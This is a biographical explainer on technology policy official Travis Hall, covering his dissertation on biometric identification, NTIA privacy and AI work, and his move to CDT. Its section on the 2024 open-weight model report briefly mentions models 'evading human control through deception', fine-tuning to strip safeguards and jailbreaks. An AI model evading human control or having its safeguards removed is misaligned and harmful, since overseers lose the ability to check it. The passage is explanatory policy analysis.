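# Travis Hall: from technology policy at NTIA to state engagement at the Center for Democracy and Technology

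## Who is Travis Hall, and what did he study before entering government?

Travis Hall is a US technology policy specialist who directs state engagement at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that advocates for digital rights and free expression. He joined the US Commerce Department in 2015 and rose to Associate Administrator at one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), where his work included privacy and later artificial intelligence. His degrees are in international relations, communications and media studies, and he wrote his doctoral dissertation on how governments identify people by their bodies.

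His current job matters because US states write a great deal of technology law. The Center on Technology Policy counted 345 such laws across 48 states in 2025, according to *Scott Babwah Brennen*, a researcher's page at New York University's CSMaP. That total covers all technology, so the number of AI laws is smaller. Legislatures also copy one another. Aileen Nielsen compared the comprehensive privacy laws of twenty-three states for a September 2026 talk on the calendar of NYU Law's weekly *Privacy Research Group* seminar. For the median definition or consumer right, roughly 90% of the text was in passages that also appear in another state's law. For companies' duties, the figure was roughly 80%. An advocate who changes a definition in an early bill may find the new wording in several later ones, although AI bills may borrow less than the privacy laws Nielsen measured.

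NTIA, where Hall spent his federal career, is the president's principal advisor on telecommunications and information policy and has more than 500 employees, according to *Alan Davidson*, the Family Online Safety Institute's profile of a former NTIA head. The agency manages the radio frequencies that federal bodies use and distributes money, including broadband subsidies that Next TV's *Open Technology Institute's Sarah Morris Joins NTIA* put at some $42.5 billion. Its powers are much weaker in policy for emerging technologies such as AI, which Davidson (2024) also counted among its tasks in *Building an NTIA to Meet This Historic Moment*. NTIA cannot write a consumer privacy rule or fine a company for misusing personal data, but it can ask the public for written comments, convene companies and advocates to negotiate voluntary rules, write reports, and advise the White House. Hall did this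 policy work in the agency's Office of Policy Analysis and Development.

CDT has no public authority. Its staff can analyze bills, testify, publish and lobby within the limits that tax law sets for charities, but legislators are free to ignore them. FOSI's *Dr. Travis Hall*, a recent speaker biography, describes his task as helping to "champion, coordinate, and strategize" CDT's policy initiatives in the states. Hall's move from NTIA to CDT changed whom he represented more than how he could influence policy, since an NTIA policy official also depends mostly on persuasion. Both institutions publish much of their written work under their own names, so an NTIA report or a CDT letter on a subject in Hall's portfolio is weak evidence of his own opinion unless he signed it or someone credits him with it.

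Readers can easily confuse Travis Hall with Joseph Lorenzo Hall, who had also worked at New York University and was CDT's chief technologist from September 2012 to October 2019. Joseph Lorenzo Hall then left for the Internet Society, a nonprofit that works on internet infrastructure. Travis Hall was at the Commerce Department then, so a CDT statement from the 2010s by "Hall" is almost certainly not his.

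### Degrees

Hall earned a BA in International Relations and an MA in International Communications from American University in Washington, and a PhD in Media, Culture, and Communication from New York University (NYU). All three degrees appear in his NTIA staff profile, *Travis Hall*, and in speaker biographies such as *Travis Hall* from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center in Colorado. These biographies share whole sentences, so they most likely come from one text that Hall or his employer sent to event organizers. If so, their agreement adds little evidence. NYU's listing of his dissertation separately supports the doctorate. The evidence for the American University degrees comes from the biographies, which is normal for such facts and no reason to doubt them. None of the biographies gives dates for the degrees.

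The NYU doctorate is a humanities and social science degree. NYU Steinhardt's *PhD Media, Culture, and Communication*, the program's current description, lists history, anthropology, sociology, political science and science and technology studies among the fields students draw on, with methods ranging from ethnography to discourse analysis. It also asks students to recognize the "long history and antecedents" of media and technology. The department's list of dissertations includes Solon Barocas's study of bias and privacy in data mining, Xiaochang Li's history of text prediction, and an ethnography of the diplomats who set quotas for bluefin tuna. Someone with this training would ask how accurately a fingerprint scanner works, but also who wanted it, what came before it, and how it changes dealings between the people who operate it and the people it scans.

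### The dissertation

Hall wrote his dissertation, *Fixing Identity*, about how states identify people through technologies of the body. He called it a "socio-historical analysis" in the subtitle. NYU Steinhardt publishes the abstract but gives no year. Fixing an identity here means tying it to something that does not change, in this case the body. His biographies describe the subject as state identification programs, "specifically those that use bodies as the media of identity", such as biometrics (identifying people by measuring their bodies, for example by fingerprint or face) and tattoos.

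A medium carries a message between two parties and affects what they can say through it. When a person deals with a government office, the message is a claim to be the person on file, and to be owed a pension or allowed through a checkpoint. A person can make that claim aloud or with a document, and either way has some say over what to present. A body scan takes away much of that control. The official scans a finger or an eye, and if the person's own account disagrees with the result, the official will usually trust the scan. Studying identification as communication means examining this exchange, including who gets to speak in it and who can check the result, whereas a purely technical study would examine only whether the match was correct.

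Hall took three cases:

- the tattooing of prisoners in the Auschwitz-Birkenau concentration camps during the Second World War;
- the US military's mobile fingerprint and iris scanning in Iraq and Afghanistan in the 2000s;
- India's Unique ID project, which was still under way when he wrote, and which gives residents a number tied to their fingerprints and irises.

The state puts a tattoo on a body, while a scanner reads features the body already has. Both methods use the body to look up a file that somebody else keeps.

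Hall grouped his cases by how closely officials control and watch individuals, whatever the purpose. His comparison therefore includes both a death camp, where the SS numbered prisoners in a system of forced labor and mass murder, and a welfare program that India's government presents as a way to deliver services. He named prisons, welfare systems and occupied territories as the settings where this control is at its peak, and argued that governments use their most stringent and inventive identification methods there. It is reasonable to compare these cases as administrative problems, though it would be badly wrong to treat them as morally comparable, and nothing in the abstract suggests that Hall meant to do so.

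Hall starts by distinguishing between governing groups and governing individuals. Soldiers can impose a curfew on a town without knowing who each resident is, but a ration that each resident may collect once requires something close to that knowledge, because otherwise the same person can collect twice. Hall claims that programs which affect people as individuals, and not merely as members of a group or class or as inhabitants of a place, need particular forms of identification.

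That alone does not explain why governments use bodies to identify people, since cards, passwords and the word of a neighbor also pick out individuals. Hall argued that identities are fluid, and that officials who have to manage the resulting anxiety look for stability in something material. A simpler explanation is that people can lend, sell or lose a card more easily than a thumbprint. These explanations could both be true, but if fraud control were the only reason, governments should lose interest in biometrics wherever the systems cost more than the fraud they prevent, whereas if Hall is right about anxiety, they should stay interested despite poor results.

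His most interesting claim is about those poor results, and it helps to know how a biometric system fails. At enrolment, a scanner records a fingerprint or iris, and software reduces the image to a set of measurements. At each later visit, the software takes new measurements and compares them with the stored ones. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the operator has to choose how similar the measurements must be for the system to accept a match. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more rightful claimants. Better sensors reduce both kinds of error but don't eliminate them.

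Governments nevertheless talk as if the errors were about to vanish. Hall called this the "alluring yet elusive promise of perfect universal identification" and considered it one of the most persistent features of policy talk about identification. He argued that the gap between promise and performance helps the officials who run such programs. If a fingerprint scanner rejects a laborer whose fingertips have worn smooth, for example, the clerk can refuse the ration on the machine's authority or treat the rejection as a temporary fault and hand the ration over anyway. Either decision looks legitimate because the perfect system is always expected soon. In Hall's account, this leeway lets officials reconcile messy reality with the abstract rules of a bureaucracy, while the routine of scanning makes their decisions look proper.

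The argument is clever but hard to test. The abstract includes the conclusions but not the field evidence, and a skeptic could say that clerks have always bent rules, with or without scanners. Supporting the claim requires cases in which officials used the technology's failures to justify discretion they would not otherwise have had.

Hall called identification "a mixed blessing" for the people who undergo these programs. It can establish their legitimate claim on the state, but the system has to treat everyone as a possible fraud in every transaction. He also argued that, to prevent deception, the authorities must hide how the system works from the same people it is supposed to make transparent. He described the results as "technological black boxes whose output is often a matter of life and death."

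Hall's inference from fraud to secrecy is questionable. Engineers routinely publish how a security system works and keep only the keys secret. But fingerprints are hard to keep secret because people leave them on whatever they touch, and operators of biometric systems have reasons to hide how they detect fakes. Hall's conclusion seems sound for some parts of a system but too strong for others, such as the rules for appealing a rejection, which a government could publish without helping impostors.

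Hall's only academic talk with a firm date was on the Indian case. On November 14, 2012, he presented "Cracks in the Foundation: India's Biometrics Programs and the Power of the Exception" to the Privacy Research Group at NYU Law. The group discusses early-stage work, so he was probably still developing the material. The calendar lists the title but no abstract, so it is unclear what he meant by "the exception". His biographies mention no book or journal article, and no published version of the talk has been found. The dissertation's abstract is therefore the main available guide to his scholarship, and anyone who wants to know how he handled his sources would have to read the dissertation.

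### Berlin, teaching and consulting

Before entering government, Hall also held a research post at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. His biographies call him a research fellow, but the institute's own page, *Travis Hall, Dr*, lists him as "Associate Researcher" and is the better authority for the title. The institute describes his research as concerned with "the governmental logics of identification programs across historical and cultural contexts". That is very close to the subject of his dissertation, so the Berlin post looks like a continuation of the same project or part of it. The institute gives no dates for his stay and lists no publications from it.

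He also taught at American University, where he had earned his first two degrees. The biographies date his teaching there to before 2015 but don't list his rank or courses.

Hall's consulting is the least documented part of his early career. FOSI's *Travis Hall*, a biography from his first years at NTIA, says he advised private companies, academic institutes and advocacy groups on the technical and policy aspects of identification, and on how these technologies might affect privacy rights. It names no clients. Later biographies omit the consulting, and the most recent ones also omit the subject of his dissertation, giving only the name of the degree. People often shorten their biographies this way as their careers lengthen. As a result, someone reading a recent conference program will see an official with a long list of technology subjects, but won't learn that he began as a specialist in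 one of them.

That specialty was close to the work he began in 2015. According to the same early biography, he was a Telecommunications Policy Analyst at the Commerce Department and focused on surveillance and consumer privacy.

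## What did Hall work on in privacy policy at NTIA?

Hall was staff lead on four internet policy projects at NTIA, according to his Silicon Flatirons biography: two multistakeholder processes (negotiations over voluntary rules) on privacy, a Commerce Department paper on the Internet of Things, and a 2018 request for public comment on consumer privacy. By the time of that biography, he had risen from analyst to Telecommunications Policy Specialist and Team Lead for Internet Policy. His subjects then included the digital divide and intermediary policy (how far online platforms are responsible for what their users post). The earlier FOSI biography lists drones and blockchain instead of those two.

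Neither biography is dated, but Hall probably became team lead in late 2018 or later. NTIA still called him a Telecommunications Policy Analyst in its September 2018 privacy request, which the Silicon Flatirons text describes as work he has led.

A staff lead at an agency like NTIA typically drafts documents, organizes meetings and answers outsiders' questions, while more senior officials approve the result. David Redl, then the head of NTIA, signed the 2018 request. Hall did this work under Barack Obama and then Donald Trump, so the positions in these papers are those of two administrations, not his own.

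### Drones

The drone process began on February 15, 2015, when Obama issued a memorandum telling NTIA to convene talks on privacy, transparency and accountability in commercial and private drone use. According to *Multistakeholder Process*, NTIA's page on the talks, the agency asked for written comments in March and held the first meeting on August 3. Participants heard background presentations and listed priority issues, and that autumn CDT, the trade association NetChoice and the law firm Hogan Lovells each proposed draft language. By late December the participants had a combined draft. They proposed changes to it until May 18, 2016, when they agreed on a text and ended the process.

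NTIA had no vote. It described its job as helping the parties clarify their positions and find compromises, "rather than substituting its own judgment." A staff lead can still influence such talks through the agenda and timing, but much of the work is routine. According to the notice for the last meeting, NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Best Practices for Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability* (2016), the public and press could attend, and webcast viewers could take part by phone and in polls. The notice listed Hall as the contact for requesting a sign language interpreter.

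He came to both processes late. John Verdi, NTIA's director of privacy initiatives, opened the October 2015 drone meeting, according to NTIA's *Agenda* (2015). Hall is the contact on the notice for the final drone meeting and on the one for the final facial recognition meeting, NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Code of Conduct* (2016). For the previous facial recognition meeting, in March 2016, the contact was still Verdi. Hall's biographies don't name the two processes he led, but the earlier biography says he had "recently successfully concluded" two on privacy. These are almost certainly the two it means, because they ended within a month of each other with him as the contact. The notices support the claim that he brought both to a close, but they don't show how much he did before spring 2016.

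The drone text, *Voluntary Best Practices for UAS Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems), covers information drones collect that identifies a particular person. Operators should give notice beforehand where practicable and publish a privacy policy. They should avoid using drones to follow people persistently unless they have consent or a compelling need. They should also get consent before using the data for marketing or to decide whether someone gets a job or credit. News organizations are exempt for First Amendment reasons. The practices are not legally binding, and an appendix tells hobbyists that "[n]o one is forcing you to obey them."

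Twenty-one companies and organizations supported the text, including Amazon, the US Chamber of Commerce and CDT, which had helped write the combined draft. Three civil liberties groups, Access Now, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sent a joint letter about the draft and are not listed as supporters. In *Finding Common Ground on UAS* (2016), NTIA called the result an important step in building consumer trust.

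### Facial recognition

The talks on facial recognition went much worse. They started in February 2014, before Hall joined the department, and came out of a 2012 privacy plan in which the White House told NTIA to convene negotiations on "legally enforceable codes of conduct." A voluntary code can become enforceable if a company publicly promises to follow it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers.

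On June 16, 2015, nine privacy and consumer advocates walked out of NTIA's facial recognition talks after 16 months. Justin Brookman signed their joint statement, published by EFF (2015), on behalf of CDT. The dispute was over opt-in consent, which would let a company identify people by face only after they had agreed. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law told Broadcasting & Cable, in *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*, that the advocates had first proposed a general opt-in rule with exceptions. When the industry side could not accept that, the advocates proposed requiring consent in a much narrower case, in which a company that people have never heard of identifies them by name on a public street. The industry side did not agree to that either. NTIA said it was disappointed and would continue with those who wanted to stay.

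It held meetings in July 2015 and March 2016, and the last on June 15, 2016. Hall gave the ten-minute welcome, according to NTIA's *Agenda* (2016). Representatives of NetChoice and the biometrics industry's association presented the draft. The subject was familiar to Hall, who had written a dissertation on how governments identify people by their bodies, although the draft did not cover governments.

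The participants who remained reached consensus that day, and NTIA posted their document, *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*. It excludes security uses such as catching shoplifters, and software that only counts visitors or estimates their age. Most of the rest is encouragement. Companies "are encouraged to" publish their practices, post a notice where cameras recognize faces, and let people control the sharing of their face data with outside firms that don't already have it. They are also encouraged to consider whether enrollment is voluntary before deploying the technology. The document doesn't recommend getting consent for the scan itself. According to one footnote, companies should take account of "personal wellness data", which looks like a leftover from another document.

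Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) objected that the guidelines give companies no advice on how to weigh the factors they are supposed to consider. This also leaves little room for FTC enforcement, since it is very hard to show that a company broke a promise to consider something. CDT's Michelle De Mooy called the guidelines "vague" and "toothless" in an interview for *Tech Industry's Facial Recognition Plan Bashed by Privacy Groups* (Roberts, 2016). In Biometric Update's *NTIA finalizes commercial facial recognition code of conduct*, she said companies should at least notify people and ask their permission, which the guidelines did not require. CDT rejected the guidelines, which came out of a process Hall closed, and he was working there about nine years later.

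NTIA defended the best practices as the first nationwide guidance on responsible commercial use of facial recognition, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. The agency conceded that the process for developing such guidance is strongest when all interested parties take part.

The general argument for voluntary codes is that they are faster than legislation. The drone industry association AUVSI argues that self-governance can also be more practical and effective, especially for an emerging industry. In 2016 there was also little prospect of a federal privacy statute, so a weak code may have looked better than no guidance. But Grant (2015), writing for the Consumer Federation of America in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, argued that companies have no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business.

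Grant's argument fits the facial recognition talks well but the drone talks less well, because companies in the drone talks accepted some limits. Under the drone text, for example, operators should not use identifying data for hiring without consent, while the facial recognition text only lists employment as something to consider. One explanation is that CDT and other advocates stayed in the drone talks and wrote part of the draft. Another is that a firm that inspects power lines gives up very little by promising not to profile people, whereas some facial recognition companies sell the ability to identify strangers. Both explanations are plausible, and two cases are too few to choose between them.

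De Mooy also told Roberts that the most active oversight of facial recognition was in the states. Illinois already required companies to ask permission before scanning a face, and an industry attempt to repeal that law had failed a few weeks earlier. The protections in the NTIA document were therefore weaker than those already required in Illinois.

### The Internet of Things green paper

To request comment, staff draft a notice with background and numbered questions, and the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may answer before the deadline, but there is no negotiation. The agency generally posts the answers unedited. Staff then read them and may use them in a report or another request, or the agency may take no further action. An agency making a binding rule must respond to significant comments, but NTIA's requests on these subjects don't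 lead to rules, so it has much more freedom in how it uses the answers. NTIA used the same procedure in 2024 for open-weight AI models.

NTIA (2016) published its request on the Internet of Things on April 6, with Hall as the contact and a deadline of May 23. The term covers physical objects, from cars to medical implants, that have sensors and network connections. NTIA first asked whether these devices raise problems that are new to governments. It then asked how to define the field, which existing laws help or hinder it, whether there would be enough radio spectrum, how to measure the economic effects, how workers would be affected, and how to handle cybersecurity and privacy.

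As the contact, Hall also received complaints. The morning after the deadline, Farance (2016), in *Dept of Commerce, Internet of Things*, wrote to him to protest that the call had been poorly announced. Farance had heard of it only the Friday before, from a colleague on a technical working group. Open calls like this one reach people who already follow the Federal Register, mostly lobbyists, lawyers and organized advocates, so the comments an agency gets are not a representative sample of public opinion.

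After a workshop in September, the Commerce Department's Internet Policy Task Force and Digital Economy Leadership Team issued a green paper, *Fostering the Advancement of the Internet of Things*, on January 12, 2017. A green paper is a non-binding document that proposes an approach for discussion. According to his biography, Hall was the staff lead.

In answer to its first question, the department concluded that the scale, scope and stakes of the technology would create opportunities and challenges "qualitatively different" from earlier ones, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2017). It still chose to reaffirm its existing approach, with specific policies for certain sectors where necessary. The law firm Wiley drew its clients' attention to this conclusion in *Commerce Releases IoT Green Paper*. The two findings are compatible if the existing approach, which relies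 on industry to take the lead, is flexible enough to cope with new problems. A skeptic would mainly have wanted the paper to establish whether it is.

The department mostly proposed to support the Internet of Things. According to NPSTC's *Commerce Lays Out Proposals for Encouraging Internet of Things* (2017), it would help provide the infrastructure and spectrum that connected devices need, and would encourage the market partly by using the technology itself. Digital Watch's *US Department of Commerce issues green paper and launches public consultation* lists guiding principles that include wide access for consumers, workers and businesses and a secure, trustworthy environment. NTIA (2017) requested comments on the paper on January 13, again with Hall as the contact. The Obama administration left office a week later, so Trump's appointees had to decide what to do with the comments.

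### The 2018 request on consumer privacy

NTIA's *Developing the Administration's Approach to Consumer Privacy* (2018) is the most consequential document from these years with Hall's name on it. NTIA published this request for comment on September 26 and allowed 30 days for responses. The European Union's data protection regulation had taken effect that May, and California had passed a consumer privacy law in June. The National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy, led the process that produced the request.

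NTIA's starting point was that privacy law tends to confuse ends with means. The aim of most rules is an informed user who consents. To make that aim legally clear, lawmakers require companies to give notice and offer a choice, and the result is long privacy policies and check boxes that help very few people. NTIA proposed to describe the results it wanted for users and leave the methods to companies. It listed seven:

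- **Transparency:** users can easily understand what an organization does with their information.
- **Control:** they have reasonable control over the data they provide, and withdrawing consent is as easy as giving it.
- **Reasonable minimization:** organizations limit what they collect, keep, use and share, to a degree that suits the context and the risk.
- **Security:** safeguards match the harm that a loss or leak could do.
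- **Access and correction:** users have "qualified" access to data they have provided, and can correct or delete it.
- **Risk management:** organizations take steps to reduce harmful uses and exposure. NTIA called this the core of the approach.
- **Accountability:** organizations answer for their own use of data and make sure that their vendors do as well.

NTIA's approach depends mostly on words like "reasonable" and "qualified". Under a conventional statute, a person who asks a company to delete a record has a right to deletion unless an exception applies. Under NTIA's approach, the company would first consider the purpose of the product, the risk to the person, its other safeguards and the cost, and then decide how far deletion would help. Stronger security could also justify collecting more data. This would spare companies some pointless paperwork, but users would struggle to know in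 advance what they were entitled to, and a regulator would have to argue about context in every case. NTIA recognized the tension between flexibility and legal clarity and asked commenters how to resolve it.

It also set eight goals for federal action. Three were to harmonize the rules, to combine legal clarity with room to innovate, and to cover all private organizations not already subject to a sector-specific law, such as the one on health records. Two others were to base regulation on risks and outcomes and to make it work smoothly with other countries' systems. The remaining goals were for the government to encourage privacy research, for the FTC to enforce the rules with adequate resources and authority, and for enforcement to be proportionate, so that small businesses with little personal data would not be the main targets.

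NTIA listed harmonization first, though it said that the goals were in no order of priority. It warned that "a patchwork of competing and contradictory baseline laws" was already forming. Companies whose products depend on scale would face higher costs, and individuals might not know their rights, which would vary with where they lived. The concern about individuals doesn't favor weak national rules over strong ones, since Congress could also make protection equal by bringing every state up to the strictest standard. NTIA did not propose a statute or call for overriding state law, although it asked whether commenters would recommend statutory changes.

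No source credits Hall with the warning in this passage. The 2016 Internet of Things request, for which he was also the contact, had warned of a "global patchwork" of national strategies. That is weak evidence that he wrote the passage, because the word "patchwork" is common in US technology policy and many people worked on both texts.

The request led to no federal privacy statute, and NTIA does not appear to have issued a final version of the approach. Its sister agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, finished the voluntary privacy framework it was developing in parallel and published it in January 2020. States kept passing privacy laws. Aileen Nielsen found heavy copying among the states' privacy laws, which suggests that they contradict one another less than NTIA feared, although a small difference in wording can still be expensive for a company if it changes which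 businesses a law covers.

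## What part did Hall have in NTIA's work on artificial intelligence?

Hall oversaw NTIA's 2024 study of open-weight AI models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download. He was acting head of the Office of Policy Analysis and Development at the time. He was also the public contact for the agency's 2023 inquiry into AI accountability, although a law professor then advising NTIA was the main author of the report that followed.

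### Senior posts

Russell Hanser became associate administrator, the head of the policy office, in February 2023, according to ExecutiveGov (2023). Perez listed privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic decision-making among his responsibilities in *NTIA Onboards Hanse, Toman for Senior Roles*. Hanser later became deputy chief legal officer of NCTA, a cable industry trade association. NCTA's announcement is undated, but he probably moved before March 21, 2024, because Hall introduced himself as acting associate administrator that day. Hall also said he had been with NTIA for seven years, although the agency's notices already named him as a contact in spring 2016. He may have been rounding, or counting from a permanent appointment.

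The heading of Hall's NTIA staff profile is "Associate Administrator", but the text lists him as Senior Advisor for Policy in the Office of the Assistant Secretary, which supports the head of the agency. It lists acting associate administrator and acting deputy associate administrator as earlier jobs. In later biographies, such as the one from FOSI, Associate Administrator is his last post before CDT and follows the advisory job. Most likely, Hall returned to the policy office with the full title, and someone at NTIA updated the heading of his profile but not the text.

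The advisory job probably began after April 2024. A staff list on NTIA's *Office of the Assistant Secretary* page includes Sarah Skaluba, whose appointment the agency announced that March. It does not include Shiva Goel, whose appointment Davidson announced on April 24. The list therefore seems to date from those weeks, and Hall is not on it. The most plausible order is:

- acting deputy associate administrator, at some point before March 2024;
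- acting associate administrator, by March 21, 2024;
- Senior Advisor for Policy, probably from some time after April 2024;
- Associate Administrator, until he left for CDT.

The last step is the least certain. The later biographies don't mention his time as acting associate administrator, so they may omit the word "acting" and list the jobs in the wrong order. The heading of his NTIA profile is some evidence against that.

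### AI accountability

In April 2023 NTIA asked the public how companies could give outsiders reliable evidence that their AI systems are legal, effective and safe. The notice in the Federal Register (2023) listed Hall as the contact for questions about it, by email or post. It contained 34 questions for the public, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), and drew more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals.

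The report came out on March 27, 2024. Its title page names Ellen Goodman as principal author and acknowledges the NTIA staff as a group. Goodman, a Rutgers law professor, had been the agency's Senior Advisor for Algorithmic Justice, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman*. Hall's name on the notice is good evidence that he worked on the consultation, but the report's conclusions should not be credited to him.

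*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain. Developers disclose what a system was trained on and where it fails, independent evaluators use that information to check the developers' claims, and regulators, courts or customers impose consequences. Auditors have little to examine if developers disclose nothing, and a company can ignore a bad audit that has no consequences. The report makes eight recommendations, including that agencies develop guidelines for auditors, work out who is liable for harm, and require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems.

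In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that businesses should be hiring more AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster, which is a real advantage. But NTIA's facial recognition talks, which Hall closed in 2016, produced voluntary rules so weak that companies could hardly break them.

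### The request on open-weight models

NTIA's study of open-weight models began with an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and send the president a report with recommendations. NTIA released its request for comment on February 21, 2024. The version in the Federal Register (2024) lists Hall as the contact, as the 2018 privacy request did.

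A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Under the order, a "dual-use" foundation model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards can still be dual-use, which makes sense because users who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

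NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) contains about forty questions. NTIA asked for forecasts, such as how long an open model takes to match a closed one, and about definitions, such as whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 entities have them, or a million. It asked how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and ordinary software, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and what hosting services such as Hugging Face should do. It also asked whether the order's computing threshold of 10^26 operations would remain a useful measure of risk.

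NTIA (2024) reported receiving 332 comments. Hall's future employer, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), submitted one on the last day. CDT also attended a meeting on open models with the Commerce Secretary, along with Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to the Department of Commerce (2024).

### What Hall said about it

The best record of Hall's own words on the project is the transcript of a panel held on March 21, 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (CSIS, 2024), Hall says that he is "overseeing this work," which is much stronger evidence of his role than his name on a notice. However, he was speaking as an official and mostly explained the assignment.

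Hall told the audience that the study covered only the weights of a small group of the most advanced models. He distinguished releasing weights from open source, which he described as a licensing system with its own principles. A developer can post weights without an open-source license, and Hall noted that license terms might be a way to limit misuse.

Hall described NTIA, which could only advise, as a bit like a "tech and telecom think tank within the administration". Other agencies would review the draft, so he expected it to offer advice they could agree on.

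Hall wanted commenters to establish clearly how much risk open weights add beyond what closed models and other technology already pose. He also wanted them to recommend specific policies, since the president could not decide what to do from a description of the risks alone. He said people worried about speculative harms should propose measures tailored to those harms and identify the capabilities that should trigger action. He also observed that this dispute was unusual because technical experts disagreed about what the models could do, whereas many technology disputes are about values. He said NTIA had no predetermined outcome.

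Hall was firmest about international cooperation, concluding that like-minded countries needed a common approach. He reported hearing that it would be "difficult if not impossible to go it alone" in reducing risk. He added that strict rules abroad could hurt an American policy of openness, because developers who feared liability in Europe might not release model weights at all.

### The July 2024 report

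NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on July 30, 2024. Hall had said the deadline was July 27 and promised to meet it, but that deadline was for delivering the report to the president, who may have received it before NTIA published it.

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk and set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk has to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from simpler models or non-AI tools such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. An open model that explains how a toxin works adds no marginal risk if a search engine gives the same explanation. But a model that can guide a novice through failed laboratory steps adds marginal risk if no closed model or earlier open model will do so.

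The last condition is reasonable because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. NTIA partly guarded against this by warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

The argument for restricting weights begins with the control a developer loses by releasing them. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a user. If a company releases the weights, users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning (a short round of further training), which takes far less money and skill than building a model. They can then run the altered model on their own computers, where the developer can't see it. Closed models are also vulnerable to "jailbreaks",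 prompts that get around their safeguards, but their developers can still respond to these after release.

Waiting for evidence of harm is risky because, as NTIA acknowledged, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models. The panel's moderator, Gregory Allen, raised a related concern that freely available model weights could give China capabilities the United States tries to withhold by restricting sales of advanced AI chips.

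The case against restrictions relied partly on NTIA's conclusion that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. NTIA warned that better multi-step reasoning could change this. Another argument, which depends less on the date, is that someone who has a design for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and skill to make it. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models, argued on Hall's panel that governments should therefore control the companies that synthesize DNA, since it is extremely hard to stop a model from producing a particular sequence.

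Open weights also have benefits that a restriction would remove. Academics can do safety research without a company's permission, hospitals can use a model without sending patient data to its developer, and small firms can compete without training a model from scratch. Skowron added that a doctoral student who can't afford a closed American model might turn to a foreign open one, so a US-only restriction could reduce the country's influence without removing the risk.

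NTIA considered restricting model weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness, and it chose monitoring. It concluded that there was too little evidence to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. According to the agency's fact sheet, NTIA (2024), the government should meanwhile refrain from restricting models already available. The advocacy group Public Knowledge accurately emphasized that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, but that is only half of NTIA's conclusion.

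The agency recommended a cycle with three steps:

- **Collect evidence:** support research, encourage standards, require audits and disclosures if appropriate, and maintain a set of risks to watch, with indicators and thresholds.
- **Evaluate it:** develop benchmarks, keep enough experts in government, and measure how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.
- **Act on it:** restrict access to models or take other measures if the risks grow.

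NTIA's best answer to the problem of late evidence is the lag between closed and open models. If open models match closed ones within months or years, officials can test the leading closed models to learn what will soon be available to everyone. This works only if they test early and the lag is long enough for them to agree on a response. Given the evidence in 2024, NTIA was right not to recommend immediate restrictions, but the safety of its policy depended on the quality of the monitoring.

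The recommendations fit what Hall had asked for in March, especially the indicators and thresholds. He may well have shaped them. But Davidson, then the head of NTIA, had stressed marginal risk when he opened the same CSIS event, and hundreds of commenters and several agencies also gave input. How much of the text Hall wrote is unknown.

### After the change of administration

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order and within a week signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, according to BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025). The new order required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one, according to the text on CustomsMobile. NTIA's report was only advice, so there was no rule to repeal.

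NTIA's advice against restricting open weights fitted well with what BGR Group describes as a shift from oversight to deregulation and innovation. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan went further, encouraging developers to release open models and assigning NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. The plan also has the Commerce Department evaluate frontier models for national security risks, which is part of the monitoring NTIA wanted. It is unclear whether anyone in government has set the thresholds for action that NTIA recommended.

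## What has Hall done and argued at CDT about state AI laws?

Hall joined CDT between late November 2024 and mid-June 2025 to run its work with state lawmakers. His known public statements about state AI laws are one co-written article and a few quotations in one news story, both from 2025. In June he and a colleague argued that a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws would harm people with disabilities. In December he said President Trump's executive order against such laws was an attempt to chill regulation, but that legislators would keep going. They have, although some of their laws are narrower than the ones they first tried to pass.

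### The job

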